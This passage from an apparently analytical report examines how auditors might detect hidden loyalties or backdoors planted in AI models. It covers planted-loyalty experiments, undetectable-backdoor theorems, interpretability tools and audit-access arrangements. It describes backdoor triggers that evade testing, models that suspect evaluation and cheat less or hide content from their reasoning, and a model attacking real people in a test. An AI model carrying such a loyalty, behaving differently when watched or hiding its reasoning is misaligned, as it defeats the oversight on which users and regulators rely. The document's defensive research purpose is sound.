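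In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" but held that this made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The absence of a back door did not help either, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and had tolerated the company's advocacy for years.

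Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute lists it beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress had meant the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated that it had different threats in mind.

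The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both results can stand, although the judges disagree about why the government acted. The majority's reasoning is harder on developers, because no company that trains its own models can show that it lacks the power to change the next one. Under that reasoning, even a perfect proof that Claude had no hidden allegiance would not have changed the result for Anthropic, because the judges had already assumed that the company meant well.

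One practical argument on the majority's side is that a government customer can lose a function it needs even when nobody acts maliciously. This happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to this sort of uncertainty when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. That uncertainty is a reason to want control over a supplier, but it has little to do with whether the supplier is hiding anything.

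On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

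Whatever the full court decides, a supplier cannot use evidence to force a customer to buy. Anthropic accepts at the start of its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Lin left the Department free to end its contracts with the company lawfully. Anthropic challenged the official label and the wider bans in court, saying they could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars as contractors dropped it too. The D.C. Circuit majority did not require a detailed investigation even for the label. In the majority's view, once Hegseth had identified a risk, he could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining each contractor's uses of Claude.

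## What testing from outside can and cannot show

Any customer can send a model prompts and read its answers, as the Department of War did before approving new versions of Claude. This is black-box access, and it reveals none of the developer's secrets. Lamerton and Roger's auditing experiment is the most direct evidence on how often such tests would catch a disloyal model.

### An audit where the answer was known

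Lamerton and Roger audited three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. All three had a planted loyalty to the same politician. It activated when a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. In conversations about a different politician, the models encouraged extreme acts at most 1% of the time.

The auditors tried five fixed techniques:

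- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of the model's answer, such as a half-finished confession, and letting it continue (a "prefill attack")
- doing the same in what looks like the model's private notes
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text about itself
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation about its loyalty

They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model, and repeated the exercise at five levels of knowledge:

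| What the auditors knew | Success rate of the best technique on any one model | All five techniques together (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The politician, but not the activation condition | 17% | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% |
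| Both | 33% | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% |

An auditor who knows both the politician and the activation condition has little left to discover, and Lamerton and Roger treat that level of knowledge as an unrealistic upper limit.

Confessions also needed checking. An AI judge flagged 106 transcripts as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers read them and found that only 71 did. Models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden loyalties, so a regulator who believed every confession could accuse an honest developer.

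Without the politician's name, Petri, the automated auditing agent, did no better than the fixed techniques, and the loyal behaviour never appeared. Petri plays the part of users over many turns, and the researchers ran 20 audits per model at each level of information. When Petri had all the details, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits, although the smallest model had given loyal-looking answers even before it was given the loyalty. The researchers also made three more versions of the middle-sized model, which acted loyally in 55% to 65% of suitable conversations. Even with all the details, Petri drew out the behaviour in only 3 of 60 audits of these versions.

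The experiment has limits. Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. The models were small by 2026 standards, and they all had the same narrow loyalty, which appeared less reliably with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make it appear more reliably, which might also make it easier to catch. A loyalty subtler than incitement to extreme acts might be harder to detect.

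Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is more optimistic. In his personal view, auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model has some awareness of it, for instance by using prefill attacks or examining the model's internals. The prefill attacks on the Qwen models found nothing until the auditors knew which politician was involved, possibly because these models had learned a narrow habit that they could not describe. Lamerton and Roger conclude that defenders will probably also need to examine models' internals and monitor training data. Such monitoring caught some of the planted examples in their experiment.

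### What a run of clean tests proves

The 3/n limit on p, the share of cases in which a model misbehaves, comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%.

This limit applies only to inputs like those the auditor tested. The auditors who knew the activation condition but not the politician made 150 attempts on the middle-sized model without exposing the loyalty. By the 3/n rule, attempts like these would expose it less than 2% of the time. Yet the same model acted loyally in 69.5% of the conversations that met its condition. The rates can differ this much because almost none of the auditors' prompts resembled those conversations.

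The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but the 30 attempts per technique were ten prompts run three times each, and a prompt that fails once will probably fail again. Similarly, an auditor who runs one questionnaire 3,000 times learns little about how the model behaves outside that questionnaire.

Choosing the right inputs matters far more than adding tests. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 10,000 meets the condition that activates a hidden allegiance, and the model then acts on that allegiance 70% of the time. An auditor reading random conversations would need about 43,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. An auditor who knew how to stage conversations that meet the condition would need only three, since the chance of three clean results would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

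### Triggers that testing cannot find

If a model's hidden allegiance is triggered by a 64-bit password, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and a billion random guesses would find the right one with a probability of about 5 in 10^11. Three thousand tests that find nothing therefore provide essentially no evidence about whether such a trigger exists.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings even a clever tester cannot do better than guessing. In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a classifier, a program that approves or refuses loans. The contractor secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few details in it.

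Their black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. If one-way functions do exist, every method of training a classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can tell from the original by sending inputs and reading outputs. A tester is efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

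The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to validly signed inputs, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find one. Seeing several validly signed inputs would not help the tester make another.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box theorem, in which the tester has all the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. This theorem covers a much narrower case, a training method called Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. The contractor follows the method except for rigging the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The researchers also describe a similar backdoor, based on a different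 assumption, for another kind of single-layer network.

Neither theorem is about large language models. The white-box theorem covers networks whose first layer is set at random and never trained, whereas a language model's developer trains all its layers at length. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The idea behind the black-box theorem probably carries over to language models, since Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote a cryptographic check directly into one's weights. But the black-box construction is not designed to hide the check from someone who reads the weights.

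The theorems also concern a backdoor that its owner must activate with a specially prepared input. A loyalty that responds to ordinary situations isn't protected from testing in this way, because a tester can create those situations too. In the Qwen experiment, the politician's supporters could trigger the loyalty without a password, and so could an auditor who convincingly posed as one of them.

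An attacker who can only poison training data has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, so can a defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

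This makes an unbreakable backdoor more likely to come from an insider who controls training than from a stranger who plants text on the internet. But this helps a customer little, since the customer has neither the weights nor any examples of the trigger. A stranger could still plant a simple secret phrase. A defender could easily reconstruct the phrase after seeing it used, but would have almost no chance of guessing it beforehand.

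### Testing for loyalty to named people

An auditor who cannot find a password can still test whether a model favours particular people. In a matched test, the auditor gives the model the same task many times and changes only the name of the person or company that stands to gain. If a purchasing assistant ranks an otherwise identical bid higher when it comes from the suspected principal's company, the name made the difference. The comparison also cancels out odd behaviour that the model shows towards everyone.

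Lamerton and Roger tried this on their middle-sized model, replacing the politician with four others. When the tests included both the name and the activation condition, the fixed techniques drew out loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the true principal and 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also separated the true principal from the others on three of four measures. But when Petri was given only the name, its scores showed no meaningful difference. A sweep therefore has to cover activation conditions as well as names.

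Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals and 500 to 2,000 others. If an auditor tested each name under 40 conditions, such as a journalist researching the principal or an engineer working for a rival, with 20 runs per condition, the 25 names would need 20,000 runs and 2,000 names would need 1.6 million. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities computationally prohibitive, which seems too pessimistic for the short list. At a dollar per run, the short list would cost $20,000 and the long one $1.6 million, which a large regulator could afford. People on the list can also serve as controls for one another.

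The more serious problem is that 20 runs can reveal only blatant favouritism. To detect a difference between 18% and 6% four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an auditor needs about 110 runs for each name. That raises the totals to 110,000 and 8.8 million. Testing so many combinations also produces false alarms. At that threshold, a fair model would fail about 50 of the 1,000 combinations on the short list by chance, so the auditor would have to repeat the failed ones with fresh runs before accusing anyone.

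Auditors also need to choose the controls carefully. Lamerton and Roger made another model with a less precise loyalty, which also encouraged extreme acts on behalf of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for those who politically resembled the one it was loyal to. An auditor who used only similar politicians as controls might see little difference and wrongly clear such a model. With very different controls, an auditor might wrongly suspect a model that has no hidden loyalty, since a model may treat a famous head of government and an obscure one differently for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

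In 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike ran a matched test on DeepSeek's R1. It requested the same kinds of code with and without details that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. R1 wrote code with severe security flaws in 19% of cases without such details, and in 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. An auditor would need about 400 runs of each version of the prompt to detect a gap of that size reliably. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to sabotage such users, and suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party's line. A matched test can thus find a harmful pattern without establishing intent, which the definition of a hidden allegiance requires.

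In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into the material they were working with.

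The narratives are evidence of a political slant, but any user could notice it by asking the right questions. Anyone can exploit the weakness against malicious instructions, so it is a security problem rather than evidence of loyalty to Beijing. The comparison would also miss any slant that Chinese and American models share. The examiner was an agency of a rival government, whose commerce secretary announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". A Chinese ministry would give the findings little weight, as Washington would a Chinese report on Claude.

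### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. In December 2026, AISI reported growing problems with this assumption in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

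Suppose a disloyal model held back from misbehaving whenever it considered that it might be in a test, and suspected nothing in ordinary use. If it considered this in 96% of tests, 3,000 clean tests would count as only 120, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. This is close to a worst case for the 96% figure, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is or acting differently. But the remaining 4% may also be the tests that look least suspicious, with nothing in them to activate a loyalty.

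Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 tasks on which it tended to cheat. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, its cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It measured cheating, and nobody has shown that a planted loyalty would respond the same way.

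In Anthropic's own audits, investigators used tools that read the internal state of Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider cannot work out how far to discount a clean result.

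Auditors cannot count on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI tests in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading a model's written reasoning revealed Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, but this method may become less useful. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

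Customers have an advantage over professional auditors because they can test a model with real work. A ministry could take last month's requests, change the names in some of them, and mix these in with today's. The model would have few clues that it was being tested. However, the ministry would learn only about its own uses of the model, and a model with web access might detect that the altered names do not match the facts. A disloyal model that holds back whenever a request looks like a test would also miss real opportunities to help the attacker if ordinary requests often looked like tests.

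Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence even if the model suspected it was being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, however the model reasoned about simulations. By the same logic, if a model favoured a principal in an audit, its developer could not dismiss the result just because the model believed the audit was an exercise.

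## Letting auditors examine the inside without giving them the model

Tests from outside fail to reveal a hidden allegiance if auditors never create the situation that activates it, or if the model detects the test. Auditors with white-box access can also examine the calculations behind each answer. Each layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. Activations encode what the model has computed about the text so far, such as that it is in French or that a request concerns a public contract.

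### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple formula that tests for one thing in a model's activations. To build a lie detector, researchers record the activations while the model writes true and false statements. They then find multipliers for the activations that make the total high for false statements and low for true ones. A high total on new text suggests the model may be lying. Probes take little compute to run, but researchers need labelled examples of whatever they want to find.

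A sparse autoencoder is useful when auditors don't know what to look for. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns, often tens of thousands or more, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + …

Its training penalises inaccurate sums and sums that use many patterns. Researchers then read the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and give it a label, such as "requests for legal advice". An auditor can search these labels for anything suspicious. But the labels are guesses, and the sums always leave out part of what the model calculated.

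### How well auditors with internal access have done

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether such access helps. They gave a version of Claude the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. For example, it added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it believed the graders liked chocolate. Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read answers, and it did not find the objective.

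This result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. The data included documents that described the graders' supposed preferences in plain English, so a team that noticed one odd habit could search for the explanation. A developer that wanted to hide an allegiance would not give auditors such documents. The objective also wasn't an allegiance to anyone, and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate.

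Researchers have since turned such games into benchmarks that measure how much more often an automated auditor succeeds when it has a certain tool (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). *AuditBench* (2026) covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It did best with black-box tools, which use another model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read the internals sometimes helped, but several that had worked well on their own did little for the investigator. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, likewise finds no clear gains for automated auditors from "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

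These results weaken the case for white-box audits, though perhaps less than they seem to. Varied prompts can elicit behaviour that ordinary conversation triggers, but almost never behaviour that needs a password. *AuditBench* also found that success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model, and *Would this change your answer?* gives the same warning about such games. That matters a great deal for hidden allegiances, because the attacker chooses the training method.

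Several groups have searched directly for triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits two weaknesses of backdoored models. Such models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so the scanner can get them to repeat fragments. Their outputs are also unusual when the trigger is present, as is their attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models. It suits backdoors in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed response, and would probably work much less well on a model that decides for itself when to help its principal.

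The other results are less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They looked for changes to the activations that would produce the action, then compared these changes with the labelled patterns of a sparse autoencoder. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

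Even if a flag comes with no explanation, a regulator could withhold approval from the model until the developer accounts for the result, provided the method rarely flags clean models. But an honest developer whose model was flagged by mistake would have no specific accusation to answer.

### Knowing a person and being loyal to them

A language model trained on internet text contains a lot of information about any famous politician. A sparse autoencoder will probably find a pattern in the model that becomes active whenever that politician comes up. Auditors therefore can't tell from the pattern whether the model is loyal to the politician. They can't tell from an association between the politician and praise either, since the training text may have contained a lot of praise.

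An auditor can also suppress the pattern to see whether the model's answers change. If a purchasing assistant stops recommending a certain company, the pattern influenced the recommendation. But suppressing it may also remove what the model knows about the company's prices and reliability, so a fair assistant might change its answer too. A pattern that is active during tasks unrelated to the company would be more suspicious. Even that check would miss a loyalty that leaves no trace in the activations until something triggers it.

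*LoyalLens*, a small research-sprint project by 2vane, tries to separate liking from loyalty. It compares two copies of a small Qwen model that differ only in that one favours a fictional principal. A probe distinguished the copies perfectly, even on text that never mentioned the principal. A second measure tracks how much the model's preference for the principal's side grows as the principal has more to gain. If the preference exists but doesn't grow, the model likes the principal without treating the principal's interests as a reason to act. 2vane found this pattern in two families of models. By this measure, even a model deliberately made loyal seemed to like the principal more than act on its behalf.

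The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because a probe can often distinguish two versions of a model whatever the difference between them. This probe also needed a clean copy of the model for comparison. A suspicious customer wouldn't have one, and a dishonest developer could supply a second disloyal model instead. The probe also failed to transfer from one principal to another, so to cover Banerjee's longer list of up to 2,000 possible principals, auditors would have to train a loyal model and a matching control for each name, or up to 4,000 models.

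### From the public interface to staff interviews

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for going beyond prompts and answers, when most outside audits of leading models relied on them. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would make a given answer most likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train a copy further to bring out behaviour that the original model suppresses. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to code, data, documents and the developer's own test results, which helps auditors decide what to test.

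| Access | What it lets auditors do | What it adds in a search for a hidden allegiance |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send prompts and read answers | Matched tests in which only the beneficiary's name changes |
| Extended interface | See how likely the model thought each possible next word, and remove the filters and system prompt | Signs of favouritism too weak to change most answers |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy further and question it again | A chance that a model trained to deny its loyalty stops denying it |
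| Weights and activations | Use probes and sparse autoencoders, or suppress a pattern | Evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes |
| Training data, logs and internal documents | Trace what went into the model and who changed it | Leads for further tests, and possibly the culprit |
| Staff interviews | Ask engineers about decisions and about gaps in the files | Evidence of intent |

Auditors don't have to take these steps in order. A regulator might obtain documents long before it can examine activations. Documents and interviews are also the only sources of evidence about intent.

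The case for white-box access has changed since 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and lists as one of the advantages of such access that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's investigators needed tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal state to judge how often such suspicion had affected its choices. However, the *AuditBench* results suggest that Casper and colleagues' conclusion about access does not yet hold for every tool. Internal access allows more kinds of examination, but current methods often fail to turn the extra information into a finding.

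### Protecting the developer's secrets and the auditor's

In the simplest form of structured access, auditors work in a room on the developer's premises, using the developer's computers, and the developer checks what they take out. This protects the weights well, because auditors never hold a copy, but the developer can watch everything they do.

In a remote arrangement, auditors send code to a computer that holds the model, and a filter releases only approved kinds of result, such as a probe's average score. Limiting the size of the results protects the weights particularly well. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two million megabytes, so a thief who could extract one megabyte a day would need more than 5,000 years to copy it. Training methods are much harder to protect this way, because a valuable trick may fit in a single paragraph. A filter that released only scores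 would also make it hard for auditors to investigate a surprising result, which often requires reading the raw text.

Neither arrangement hides the tests from the developer, which could train the next version to pass them or send the auditors' questions to a clean copy of the model. The developer can offer some protection by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, before it learns what the tests are. It then can't swap in another model undetected. To keep the tests secret throughout, the auditors' code has to run on a machine that neither side can look into, as in the demonstration by Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined. This secrecy depends on the machine's hardware being trustworthy.

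In practice, companies have mostly relied on contracts and trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved in at Anthropic, where they work with company equipment and internal tools.

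### What METR saw, and what it could publish

METR's earlier reviews show how much outsiders can assess with less access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) arguing, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

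Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were still limited, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

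This reassurance applies poorly to hidden allegiances. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe could still favour one supplier in a price comparison. The report does include a closely related claim, that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, but in the public version the argument for it takes up less than one page of a section of more than 60 pages. Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement about catastrophic risk is therefore very weak evidence that Claude serves no hidden principal.

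METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts before. For its 2025 review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR saw an unredacted draft and obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. That May, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and published both its original review and an update that anticipated changes to the company's report. This record may reassure a distrustful reader somewhat, because METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments even when it accepted their conclusions.

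METR learned more when it had greater access, but it could publish less of what it learned. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to extensive private data for the assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

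In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A captured auditor would probably have left out such a disagreement.

Jurkovic and colleagues had the opposite arrangement, in which Anthropic redacted nothing from their review but they had seen only Anthropic's report. A regulator that trusts METR should prefer METR's later assessment, but a rival state has little reason to, because it has to accept METR's word for evidence it cannot see.

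### Independence, pay and the right to publish

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations. As of 2025, it had declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free use of their models. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, meets the standard less clearly. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, so an adverse finding could hurt Accenture's own sales.

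Auditors can depend on a developer for more than money. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with a similar friendship might have to withdraw from an audit. When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority. This dependence matters most if an executive is the suspect, because the evaluators would be investigating someone who can end their access.

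Auditors now have more freedom to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review. Under the October arrangement it has no veto over the embedded team's conclusions, according to Boero, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Outsiders need to know when this happens. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to their conclusions. If an auditor isn't allowed to make such a statement, readers can't tell whether a report has been censored.

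### Who can demand access

Developers granted most of the access described so far at their own discretion. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) publicly promised outside audits by signing a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

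None of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish any work, and the published list of commitments sets no minimum level of access. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that only sends prompts to the model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Who oversees the accord would also matter to a foreign government. The vice chairs of the task force that agreed on the deadlines include Emil Michael, who made the Department of War's technical case against Anthropic. He has good reason to want American models free of foreign loyalties, but a Chinese ministry would be unlikely to rely on him to expose a model's hidden loyalty to the United States.

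The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not name weights or activations, but "technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them.

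Companies that sign the voluntary code accompanying the Act commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Hidden allegiance is not on the list, so a regulator would have to treat it as a form of loss of control or harmful manipulation.

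American states have so far mainly required disclosure. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits. The law he signed in September 2025 instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they use outside evaluators, and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. As signed, neither law gives auditors the right to examine a model. California's protection for employees may still matter, because an engineer told by an executive to plant a hidden loyalty could report it, and probes can't yet reliably detect one.

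## What published red-team results are worth

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find faults before an enemy does. A developer whose models are suspected of a hidden allegiance could report that its red team looked for one and found nothing. Outsiders can't tell what that result is worth until they know the team's detection rate, which is the share of disloyal models it would catch.

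Two red teams could publish the same statement that they found no hidden loyalty in a model, even if one team finds 60% of planted loyalties and the other finds 5%. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is disloyal. Of 1,000 such models, 20 would be disloyal and 980 clean. The first team would catch 12 of the 20, leaving 8 disloyal models among the 988 it passed, so its clean result would lower the customer's suspicion to about 0.8%. The second team would catch one and miss 19, so its clean result would lower the suspicion only to about 1.9%.

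False alarms barely change the value of a clean result, but they matter a great deal when a team reports a loyalty:

| Disloyal models the team flags | Clean models the team flags | Suspicion after a clean result | Suspicion after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 5% | 0% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.9% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 2.1% | 1% |

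If the better team flags one clean model in ten, about nine in ten of its accusations are wrong. The team in the last row flags a larger share of clean models than of disloyal ones, so its accusation is slight evidence that a model is clean.

A second red team helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent teams each find 60% of disloyal models, together they miss 16%, and two clean results would lower the estimated chance that the model is disloyal to 0.3%. Teams that use the same tools tend to miss the same models, so the second result might add almost nothing.

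### Measuring the detection rate

The detection rate has to come from a planted-loyalty test, and a developer that sets its own test can make it easy. An outside firm should therefore plant the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar exercises, led by the US government, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. The outside firm should work on isolated copies of the developer's own model, because auditors who do well on a small open model may do much worse on a frontier one.

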